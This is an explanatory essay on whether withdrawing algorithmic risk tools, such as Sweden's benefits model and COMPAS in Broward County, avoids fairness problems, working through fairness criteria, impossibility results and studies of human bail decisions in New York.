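# Whether Removing Algorithms Avoids Their Fairness Problems, and What Human Decisions Trade Off

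## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Courts, welfare offices, hospitals and employers use software to estimate, for example, how likely a person is to miss a court date or make an error on a benefit claim. These estimates help them decide whom to detain, investigate, treat or hire. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such software treats groups of people fairly. When someone shows that a tool is unfair, the organisation using it can repair it, or withdraw it and return to a human-only process, in which people decide without an algorithm. Withdrawing the tool ends the software's mistakes, but whether people are then treated better depends on how staff decide without it.

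Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, faced this choice over a model that scored parents who claim an allowance for staying home with a sick child. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation. In November 2024 two news organisations published an analysis of data from 2017. Women were more than 1.5 times as likely as men to be selected, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, although a random sample showed that women made no more mistakes on their applications. The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025, and the agency replied that it had already stopped using the model and had no plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records that the authority then closed the case without ruling on the model itself. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish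 welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it stopped using the model because it wanted to check it against the European Union's new AI Act. The agency added that it now receives absence data from employers and expects these data to be fairly accurate. So the model was replaced at least partly by new data, and not by staff judgement alone.

Oregon's child welfare department had built a "fairness correction" into the tool that helped hotline workers decide which reports of abuse to investigate, a spokesman said in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022). The department still replaced the tool with a process that officials expected to be more racially equitable, according to PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (2022).

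The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports two findings by internal auditors at New York City's child welfare agency. They found that the data behind the agency's model probably carried "some implicit and systemic biases", and that the model was better at predicting which past cases had ended in harm than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. A decision to withdraw the model should rest on comparisons like the second, between the tool and its alternative. But that comparison concerns accuracy, and an accurate procedure can still be unfair. Comparing the model with the earlier criteria on fairness requires some additional terms.

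### Score, threshold, decision

A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely a person is to have a given outcome. It affects people only after somebody picks a threshold, the score above which a person is flagged, and somebody acts on the flag. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) gives the example of college admissions, where a prediction of how an applicant will perform becomes a decision to admit or reject only when the college applies a threshold to it.

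The threshold for flagging someone should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the score *p* is an accurate probability, a wrongful flag does harm *F*, a missed case does harm *M*, and correct decisions do no harm. The expected harm is then (1 − *p*) × *F* from flagging a person and *p* × *M* from leaving them alone, so flagging is less harmful whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the textbook case in *Classification*, a chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. If a wrongful investigation is four times as bad as a missed case, the threshold rises to 80%. Data on claimants cannot supply *F* and *M*, so someone has to judge how bad each mistake is.

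Often no one chooses the threshold. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, points out that much of the research avoids this choice by assuming a fixed resource to allocate. For example, an agency with enough staff for 5,000 investigations can flag the 5,000 highest-scoring cases, so its staffing determines the threshold.

The decision is a further step, and in bail, child protection and benefit control an official usually makes it with advice from software. An override is a decision by the official that departs from the software's recommendation. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) uses a broad definition of automated decision-making that covers everything from systems that make the final decision to those that only offer commentary along the way. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read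 every entry in a register of 409 AI systems that Canada's federal government published in November 2025, and found a class of tools that recommend or direct what an officer does next. The officer keeps formal authority over those cases, but they argue that such a tool can narrow the officer's room for judgement, particularly if its advice matches the targets managers use to assess staff. They relied on the register's wording and did not observe officers at work, so their evidence shows how a tool could steer officers but not how much any tool does.

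Agencies sometimes answer the fairness complaint by pointing out that an official is involved. Försäkringskassan told Lighthouse Reports that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. A human does make the decision to stop a payment, but the score triggered the decision to investigate, and an investigation can itself leave a family short of money for rent and food. The New South Wales Ombudsman has warned agencies there that having a person somewhere in the process does not remove a tool's effect on people's rights, according to iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*.

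### Four quantities from one table

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 1,000 benefit claims, some of which contain an error. The agency flags some of the 1,000 for investigation.

| | Claim has an error | Claim has no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 630 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 300 of 1,000, or 30%. It does not depend on who flags the claims.

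The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that are flagged, here 70 of 700, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of cases with the outcome that are missed, here 120 of 300, or 40%. The predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome. Of the 250 flagged claims, 180 had an error, so the predictive value is 72%.

The denominator matters because the 70 wrongly flagged claims are 10% of the error-free claims but 28% of the flagged ones, and both figures fit the loose description "how often it wrongly accuses people". Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate by dividing by the flagged total, which gives a different quantity (100% minus the predictive value). Overall accuracy is less useful than any of these. The table's decisions are right 81% of the time, but a rule that flagged nobody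 would be right 70% of the time and catch no errors.

If the agency now lowers the threshold until it flags 400 claims, and this catches 240 of the 300 errors, the false negative rate falls from 40% to 20%. The false positive rate rises to about 23%, because 160 of the 700 error-free claims are now flagged. The predictive value drops to 60%, while the base rate stays at 30%.

An agency rarely has data for all four cells. If it investigates only the claims it flags, it never learns how many errors are in the second row. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects human deciders too. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court. The Swedish analysis was possible only because the agency had investigated 1,047 randomly chosen people as well as the 5,082 the model picked. Lighthouse used the random sample to estimate how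 many of the 977,730 applicants belonged to each group and how many in each group had made mistakes. It then subtracted the mistakes the model had caught to get the number the model had missed.

The target is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, and it may not be what the agency cares about. The Swedish data record whether an investigator found a mistake, not whether the parent meant to cheat. To estimate fraud, the agency counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as deliberate. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications were fraudulent. When Lighthouse raised the cutoff to four days, the share fell to just over 6%.

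### Four fairness criteria

A fairness criterion specifies which of these quantities should be equal across groups. Applying one means drawing the table separately for each group and comparing those quantities.

Equal selection rates, called independence or demographic parity in the technical literature, require the same share of every group to be flagged, regardless of outcomes. This criterion addresses the complaint "you investigate people like us more often". It appeals to the idea that all groups have an equal claim to be chosen, or to be left in peace. Its weakness is that it ignores who within each group is chosen. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company meets the criterion, but the people it selected carelessly do worse on average, and their group acquires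 a bad track record that the company itself produced.

Equal error rates, also called separation or equalized odds, require the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. This criterion addresses the complaint of someone who filled in a form correctly but was investigated anyway, and whose group has more of its innocent members investigated than other groups do. Where being selected is a good thing, as in hiring, false negatives do the harm, because each is a qualified person turned away. Defenders of the criterion say it shows who is harmed by the mistakes. However, if the recorded outcomes used to identify mistakes already reflect an injustice, equalising the error rates does not help.

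Equal predictive value requires flags to be right equally often in every group. If this fails, members of one group can complain that flags against them are wrong more often than flags against others, yet are acted on just as readily. Governments often prefer this criterion, in Lighthouse's experience, while civil rights groups tend to look at who bears the burden of investigations.

Calibration applies to the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. Among people with a score of 0.7, 70% should have the outcome, and this should hold within each group. This addresses the worry that the same score could indicate different likelihoods of the outcome for different groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden regards calibration within groups as the only common statistical criterion that fairness requires. Calibration still describes everyone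 with a given score collectively, not any one person among them.

Scores can be calibrated in two groups without having equal predictive value. Suppose the threshold for flagging someone is 0.5, and every flagged person scores 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in another. If the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, flags are right 60% of the time in the first and 90% in the second.

These criteria can disagree about a single tool, and in Sweden they did. For women, the selection rate, the false positive rate and the predictive value all pointed the same way. Women who had made no mistake were more than 1.7 times as likely as such men to be flagged, and flags on women were slightly less reliable. People with a foreign background were about 2.5 times as likely to be selected as people with a Swedish background, and 2.4 times as likely to be flagged when they had made no mistake. Yet flags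 on them were right *more* often, by a factor of 1.2. On predictive value it is people with a Swedish background who have the complaint. (The model selected only about half of one percent of all applicants, so the rates behind these ratios are small.)

The agency also had its own two-step test. The first step flags a group if its share of the people the model selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Only flagged groups go on to the second step, which checks a loose version of predictive value. Lighthouse ran the 2017 data through both steps, and the model passed. Lighthouse also calculated that a model that selected nearly four times as many women as men would pass the first step.

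The disagreement extends beyond Sweden. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) restates that a single threshold for everyone typically cannot satisfy the criteria when they apply to decisions, and that equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal predictive value are generally incompatible outside trivial cases. Any procedure therefore strikes some balance between them, and a balance that nobody has chosen is a default trade-off. For models, the default typically favours calibration. According to *Classification*, training for accuracy alone tends to produce calibrated scores, provided the model can infer group membership from the data, but nothing in that training makes the error rates equal.

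### Two claims and a rival

The first claim to test is that people deciding without an algorithm make the same kind of trade-offs. Karen Hao and Jonathan Stray assert in MIT Technology Review that human judges make the same forced trade-offs now and have done so throughout history. If they are right, an agency that stops using its algorithm replaces one balance of errors with another, which may be better or worse.

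The second claim is that software at least lets somebody choose the trade-off, whether or not agencies use that opportunity. According to Narayanan, officials in a traditional bureaucracy work out their values while making policy, so they never make them explicit, whereas an algorithmic bureaucracy has to state them. He doesn't see this as purely an advantage. He argues that decision-makers have no principled way to write down their goals in advance, and that the job can fall to engineers who have no authority to do it.

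The rival claim is that some uses of algorithms should end whatever their error rates. A person could accept both of the other claims and still hold this one. Narayanan argues that even if COMPAS, the American reoffending score known for its racial disparities, had shown no disparity, jailing people for what they might do would still need a justification. He leaves open whether it has one. Amnesty International went further in June 2026, calling for a ban on AI risk profiling in policing, migration and welfare, partly because it thinks no one can build a neutral profiling system from data about people (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*).

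## Broward County, Florida: why the conflict binds people as well as software

A few lines of arithmetic support Hao and Stray's claim that human judges make the same trade-offs as software. Researchers worked them out while trying to understand a dispute about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of risk scores that Northpointe, now equivant, sells for use in American courts. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a questionnaire. The software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including the risk of committing a new crime, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

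### What ProPublica and Northpointe each measured

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and had searched court records for later arrests. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, a new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, but traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing did not. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, and ProPublica treated any higher score as a flag. Its counts give these rates:

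| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

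Northpointe, now equivant, looked at the bottom row. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias, on the grounds that its scores predict equally well for both races. COMPAS's flags were correct about six times in ten for both races, and slightly more often for Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that other researchers tested COMPAS for calibration and that it passed.

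Raising the threshold doesn't remove the gap in error rates, though some critics thought ProPublica had set it too low. When ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 or more as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of thresholds.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because the data have faults. ProPublica matched people to court records by name and date of birth, and almost 4% of the matches were wrong in the 400 cases it checked. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also reports an important problem with the datasets ProPublica built to measure reoffending within two years. But better data would not have ended the argument, because the two sides mostly disagreed about which row of the table measures bias. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness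 Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) makes this point about the whole debate.

### Why the rows cannot all be equal

Chouldechova showed that the gap ProPublica found follows from the equality Northpointe defended. The proof uses only the quantities in the table. In it, *N* is the number of people in a group, *p* is the group's base rate, PPV is the predictive value, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate.

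- The group contains *pN* people who have the outcome. The decider catches a share (1 − FNR) of them, which makes *pN* × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
- A share PPV of all flags is correct, so every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
- All the wrong flags fall on the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not have the outcome. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels:

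FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor, the odds of having the outcome, differs whenever the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. A decider can make any two of the three rates equal, and the third then has to differ:

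| Made equal | Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 50% | 300 | 200 | **40%** | 40% | 60% |
| | 20% | 120 | 80 | **10%** | 40% | 60% |
| FPR and FNR | 50% | 300 | 50 | 10% | 40% | **86%** |
| | 20% | 120 | 80 | 10% | 40% | **60%** |
| FPR and PPV | 50% | 75 | 50 | 10% | **85%** | 60% |
| | 20% | 120 | 80 | 10% | **40%** | 60% |

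The 20% group is treated the same way in all three pairs of rows. In the top pair, an innocent member of the 50% group is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an innocent member of the 20% group. The middle pair has equal error rates, which makes a flag much weaker evidence against a member of the 20% group. The bottom pair equalises the measures that ProPublica and Northpointe each cared about most, but the decider then misses 425 of the 500 cases in the 50% group.

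The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the decider never flags anyone wrongly. Neither was true in Broward County. Even if COMPAS had had the same predictive value (63%) and false negative rate (28%) for white defendants as for Black ones, the difference in base rates would have produced false positive rates of 27% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants.

The derivation uses only counts of people and ratios of those counts. It doesn't depend on how the decider chose whom to flag, so the identity applies equally to a program that flags 500 people and a judge who jails 500. It applies even when nobody can check the outcome, as with jailed defendants who get no chance to reoffend, because the rates depend on what people would have done, not on what anyone recorded. It also applies to a lottery, where flags drawn at random would be right 50% of the time in one group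 and 20% in the other.

Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, extends the result and states that it covers human as well as algorithmic predictions. He adds another measure, the ratio of flags to people who have the outcome, which he regards as perhaps the most intuitive test of whether a decider is harsher on one group. COMPAS flagged 2,174 Black defendants, 14% more than the 1,901 who reoffended, and 854 white defendants, 12% fewer than the 966 who reoffended. Miconi proves that when base rates differ, a fallible decider can equalise across groups at most one of this ratio, the pair of error rates, and the pair of predictive values (for flags and for non-flags).

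### The same conflict for scores

The identity applies to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not have it. A method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

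A short argument shows why. Because calibrated scores match how often the outcome occurs, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *y* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *x* the average score of people who don't. Then *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, which rearranges to:

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

This has the same form as Chouldechova's identity. If the base rates are 50% in one group and 20% in the other, and people who have the outcome average a score of 0.6 in both groups (*y*), then people who do not have it must average 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second (*x*). Both averages can match across the groups only if prediction is perfect, with *y* equal to 1 and *x* equal to 0.

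Kleinberg and colleagues write that the result is equally true of "a system of human decision-makers". That is correct for people who give scores, but most judges never write down a probability, and a person who gives no scores can't be calibrated or uncalibrated. The theorem covers a parole board that rates prisoners from 1 to 10, once somebody works out what each rating means in practice. Chouldechova's identity is the relevant result for a judge who only detains or releases people.

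Dividing the work between software and people doesn't avoid the problem either. Raghavan describes designs in which a program decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. The program can satisfy all the criteria on the cases it keeps, for example if both groups have the same base rate among those cases. But the whole process, including the person's decisions, must still violate at least one criterion. He concludes that the difficulty comes from predicting risk, whether a program or a person does it.

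### Untrained people and the same defendants

The arithmetic shows that people must leave some rate unequal, but not which rate or which group does worse. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested this in 2018 by asking members of the public to judge defendants from ProPublica's data. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of a defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of previous offences, and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, they learned whether they were right.

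Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. About 20 people judged each of the 1,000 defendants, and pooling their answers raised accuracy to 67%. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) presented this as showing how little the software adds. But the crowd and the software agreed on only 69% of the defendants, so replacing one with the other would have changed the prediction for almost a third of them.

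The descriptions left out race, but the participants still made more false positives about Black defendants, as a news report in the AI Incident Database notes. In Dressel and Farid's results, the pooled answers wrongly predicted a new crime for 37% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the white ones. The figures for COMPAS on the same people were 40% and 25%. The pooled answers missed 29% of Black reoffenders and 40% of white ones, while COMPAS missed 31% and 48%. The racial gaps were somewhat smaller in the pooled answers than in COMPAS's predictions, but they ran in the same direction.

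Dressel's explanation, in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, is that Black Americans are more likely to have previous crimes on their record. Anyone who treats a long record as a sign of risk will therefore flag more of them, including more who will not reoffend. Removing race from the file does not prevent this, because the record remains.

The experiment is good evidence that a human-only process *can* reproduce the pattern ProPublica objected to. It is weaker evidence about judges. The participants had no training and never saw a defendant, and the descriptions gave them little except the facts that predict reoffending best. (Equivant complained, in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, that the study wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but this has no bearing on the participants' errors.)

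Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. They then made the conditions more like a court's. They stopped telling some participants whether they had been right, since a judge seldom finds out quickly, and used other datasets in which fewer people reoffended. When the task was to predict violent crime, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they greatly overestimated the risk. Predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime would have been about as accurate as COMPAS, so rankings are a better test here. In a dataset from a southwestern state, with fuller descriptions of each person, the half that participants thought riskiest contained 58% of the eventual reoffenders, compared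 with 74% for the half that an existing risk tool ranked highest.

Less accurate predictions can also widen the gap in false positive rates between groups. In the two hypothetical groups above, a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% gave false positive rates of 40% and 10%. If a less accurate decider has a predictive value of 50% in both groups and the same false negative rate, those rates become 60% and 15%, and the gap grows from 30 percentage points to 45. An agency that replaces a tool with less accurate people could therefore increase the disparity that led it to act.

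### How large the gaps have to be

Neither the identity nor the theorem requires gaps as large as those in Broward County. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) observe that people who build these systems seldom need rates to match exactly. Depending on the use, they might accept a difference in false positive rates of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. With that tolerance, Bell and colleagues find large sets of possible models that come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and predictive value together, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported the analysis.

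Suppose, for example, that COMPAS had flagged 28% of the Black defendants in Broward who did not reoffend, instead of 45%, and missed 52% of those who did, instead of 28%, with the results for white defendants unchanged. The identity then gives a predictive value of 64% for Black defendants. All three rates would be within about five points of those for white defendants, whereas the actual gaps in the error rates were about 20 points.

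That would have meant about 300 fewer Black defendants wrongly flagged and about 450 more reoffenders missed. It would probably also have required a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white ones, which many people would call unfair in itself. The arithmetic shows only that the rates are consistent with one another, not whether the COMPAS scores could achieve them.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction. This result and that of Bell and colleagues can both be true, because a tolerance of five points is far from zero.

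A tolerance in percentage points is easy to meet when a procedure flags very few people, because every group's false positive rate is then tiny, and so is the difference between any two groups. The Swedish benefits model selected so few applicants that it would easily pass a five-point test on false positives, despite the large relative gap between women and men. This may partly explain why Bell and colleagues find that fairness is easier to achieve when an agency has fewer places to fill.

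So a weaker claim about human deciders still holds. If base rates differ, a human-only process has to leave some gap, but as with software, the gap could be small enough to accept. The theorem alone therefore doesn't excuse any particular disparity. Miconi likewise warns that the incompatibility should not become "a cover for obvious injustices".

### Whether the recorded base rates are the right ones

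The base rates of 51% and 39% used so far count arrests rather than offences. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same offence, the recorded gap is larger than the gap in behaviour. In the extreme case, the two groups reoffend equally often, and the theorem's exception for equal base rates applies to actual reoffending but not to arrests.

This is a serious objection to the data, but going back to human judgement doesn't answer it. Judges read the same arrest records, and they can't see undetected crimes either. If the true base rates are equal, a procedure that treats both groups evenly may exist, but a judge would have no better way to recognise it than a programmer would. A programmer can, however, build an assumption about the bias into the model. Raghavan cites work by Blum and Stangl showing that, under certain assumptions about how the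 data became biased, requiring equal error rates makes a model more accurate.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

If most of these criteria have nothing to do with fairness, people and software can both violate them without doing anything unfair. Hedden argues for this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, using an example that gives no reason to suspect prejudice. Everyone gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, and the obvious method is to predict heads whenever the label is above 0.5.

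In Room A, 12 people hold coins marked 0.75 and 8 hold coins marked 0.125. In Room B, 10 people hold coins marked 0.6 and 10 hold coins marked 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, each room has 10 heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the predictive values are 75% and 60%. The method ignores which room a person is in, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair procedure can violate all of these criteria, so fairness requires none of them. Calibration within groups is the exception, because reading the labels cannot violate it.

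The rates differ because Room A's coins are easier to call. A group's error rates depend on how many clear cases it contains as well as on how the decider treats people, which is why the researchers Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel also distrust error rates as a measure of unfairness.

Hedden accepts that race is very unlike a randomly assigned room. Race affects people's lives, and therefore the features that software and judges rely on. He also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that bad consequences can be a good reason to abandon a predictor that is fair in itself. He argues that unequal error rates alone do not show that a predictor is unfair.

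The main reply is that courts act on predictions, so unequal error rates can lead to unequal penalties whether or not we call the score unfair. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose argument Raghavan summarises, holds that calibration measures whether a belief is accurate, whereas fairness is about what we do to people. Chouldechova shows how the harm arises in a simple model in which everyone flagged as high risk gets a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is the length of the increase multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS gap of 21 percentage points and an increase of ten months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

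Neither Hedden's view nor Hellman's gives much support to the idea that withdrawing software restores fairness. If Hedden is right, ProPublica's figures did not show that COMPAS was unfair, and the people who replace it should be tested on whether their judgements of risk mean the same thing for every group. If Hellman is right, error rates matter as much for a judge as they do for software.

### Judges who are not predicting

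The identity also holds for a judge who objects that predicting reoffending isn't the job. Raghavan cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who argues that punishment should depend on what a person has done and not on what they are likely to do. A judge who follows this view and sentences purely by the gravity of the offence still divides defendants into those who go to prison and those who don't. Anyone who later learns who reoffended can calculate the same rates from those decisions.

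But a prisoner who would never have reoffended is a "false positive" only if the sentence was meant to prevent reoffending. If it was meant to punish a serious crime, the sentence was not a mistake, and unequal false positive rates do not show that the judge erred more often about one group. The arithmetic still holds, but its relevance depends on the purpose of the decision. This objection is stronger for sentencing than for release before trial, where much of the decision depends on what the defendant might do next.

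The purpose of a risk score also determines which errors do harm. Another legal scholar, Sandra Mayson, proposes treating a high score as a sign that someone needs support. Base rates would still differ, so the offers would be miscalibrated or have unequal error rates. But few people would complain about an unnecessary offer of help, and the serious errors would be false negatives, people who needed help and were never offered it.

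## New York City and Harris County: measuring what judges do without a score

Bail hearings are a good place to look for these trade-offs in human decisions because the judge's task is mostly prediction. From 2008 to 2013, New York law required judges setting bail to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date, whereas most states also count the risk of a new crime. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) describes New York City hearings that usually lasted a few minutes, over a video link to the jail. The judge typically saw the charge, the criminal record and a release recommendation that a local nonprofit had calculated from a six-item checklist. This recommendation was mechanical but very different from a modern risk score, and judges had considerable discretion in how they used it.

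### The half of the table that nobody sees

A judge's error rates are hard to measure because we can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. If a hypothetical judge detains 30 of 100 defendants and releases the other 70, and 14 of those 70 miss court, we still don't know how many of the 30 would have missed court.

| | Would miss court | Would return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
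| Detained | ? | ? | 30 |
| Released | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | ? | ? | 100 |

If all 30 detained people would have come back, the judge wrongly detained 30 of the 86 defendants who would have returned, a false positive rate of 35%. If none of them would have, the rate is zero. The false negative rate could be anything from 32% to 100%. Collecting more cases doesn't solve this selective labels problem, because every new detention adds another unknown.

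New York's records also don't show what detained defendants would have done if released. Arnold and colleagues count a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends as misconduct. Based only on what released defendants did, the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released could be anywhere from 20% to 44% for white defendants and from 23% to 54% for Black defendants, so either group could have the higher rate.

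Assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same age, charge and record can make judges look harsher than they are. Judges see things that the file leaves out. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, gives the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo. If judges use such details well, the people they detain are riskier than their records suggest.

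### Why released defendants are a misleading sample

Another shortcut is to ignore the missing row and compare only the people whom judges released. This assumes that a judge who is biased against Black defendants will release only the safest of them, so released Black defendants should be less likely than released white defendants to miss court or be arrested again. In New York they were 6.6 percentage points more likely to do so, which by this test means the judges favoured them.

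The test fails because it compares averages, whereas bias appears at the line between release and detention. Suppose a judge can see each defendant's true risk of a new arrest, and two groups of 100 people look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk members | 80 people at 10% | 50 people at 30% |
| Higher-risk members | 20 people at 40% | 50 people at 40% |

An even-handed judge who releases anyone with a risk of 40% or less will release everybody. The police later arrest 16% of group A and 35% of group B. Now suppose a second judge detains the 50 higher-risk members of group B but releases people in group A who pose the same risk. The police then arrest 16% of the released members of group A and 30% of those in group B. Because the released members of group B are arrested more often in both cases, anyone using the test would conclude that both judges favour group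 B, even though the second judge is biased against it.

Economists call this the infra-marginality problem. The averages include many people far below the risk cutoff whom almost any judge would release. A better comparison uses only the riskiest people the judge was still willing to release. For the harsher judge, their risk is 40% in group A and 30% in group B. However, court records don't show which decisions were close.

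### How lenient judges fill in the missing row

Arnold and colleagues get around the missing outcomes by using the way New York's courts scheduled their judges. The method takes four steps.

1. **Find judges with comparable defendants.** The courts rotated judges through arraignment shifts, and defendants came before whichever judge was sitting, usually soon after arrest. For people arrested at the same time and place, the choice of judge was close to random. Two judges on the same kind of shift therefore saw the same mix of risk, even though nobody knew what that mix was.

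2. **Compare judges of differing leniency.** A judge who released everybody would leave no missing row. The share of that judge's defendants who committed misconduct would be the underlying risk for everyone, since all the judges drew from the same pool.

3. **Extend the trend to a judge who releases everybody.** No such judge exists, but some come close. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants find that 20%, 23% and 26% of those released miss court. A straight line through these points reaches 29% when the release rate reaches 100%, so 29% is the estimate of the underlying risk.

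4. **Fill in the table.** If 29 of every 100 defendants would miss court, and the hypothetical judge above released 14 of them, then the other 15 are among the 30 people in detention. The remaining 15 detained people would have returned. That judge's false positive rate is 15 out of 71, or 21%, and the false negative rate is 14 out of 29, or 48%.

Repeating this separately for each race gives each group's underlying risk. Arnold and colleagues did so with 595,186 cases and 268 judges. They first checked that defendants' characteristics did little to predict how lenient their assigned judge was, as random assignment requires.

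The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. To see how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a straight line, a curve, and a flexible line that depends mostly on the most lenient judges. The estimates of underlying risk were 34%, 32% and 35% for white defendants, and 40%, 39% and 44% for Black defendants. They used the flexible line's estimates for their main results because these gave the lowest estimate of discrimination. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people, and not, for example, by how much bail they set.

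### How much of New York's racial gap was discrimination

New York's judges released 77% of white defendants and about 70% of Black defendants. After adjusting for the court and time of each case, Arnold and colleagues found a gap of 6.8 percentage points. They attribute 4.2 points of it, or 62%, to discrimination, and the rest to differences in risk that an ordinary comparison would miss. With either of their other two sets of risk estimates, discrimination accounts for 79% of the gap. Closing the 4.2-point gap by releasing more people would have meant releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

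"Discrimination" here means the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. It covers both a judge's prejudice and neutral-looking habits that affect one race more, and it does not require intent. American lawyers call this disparate impact. In the terms used for COMPAS, it is a weighted average of how much more often judges wrongly detain Black defendants and how much more often they wrongly release white ones. ProPublica based its case on these two error rates.

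This is why Arnold and colleagues don't simply compare defendants with the same charge and record. That comparison shrinks the release gap to 5.2 points. But if the police have arrested Black residents more readily, a judge who relies on past arrests passes that disparity on, and adjusting for the record would hide it.

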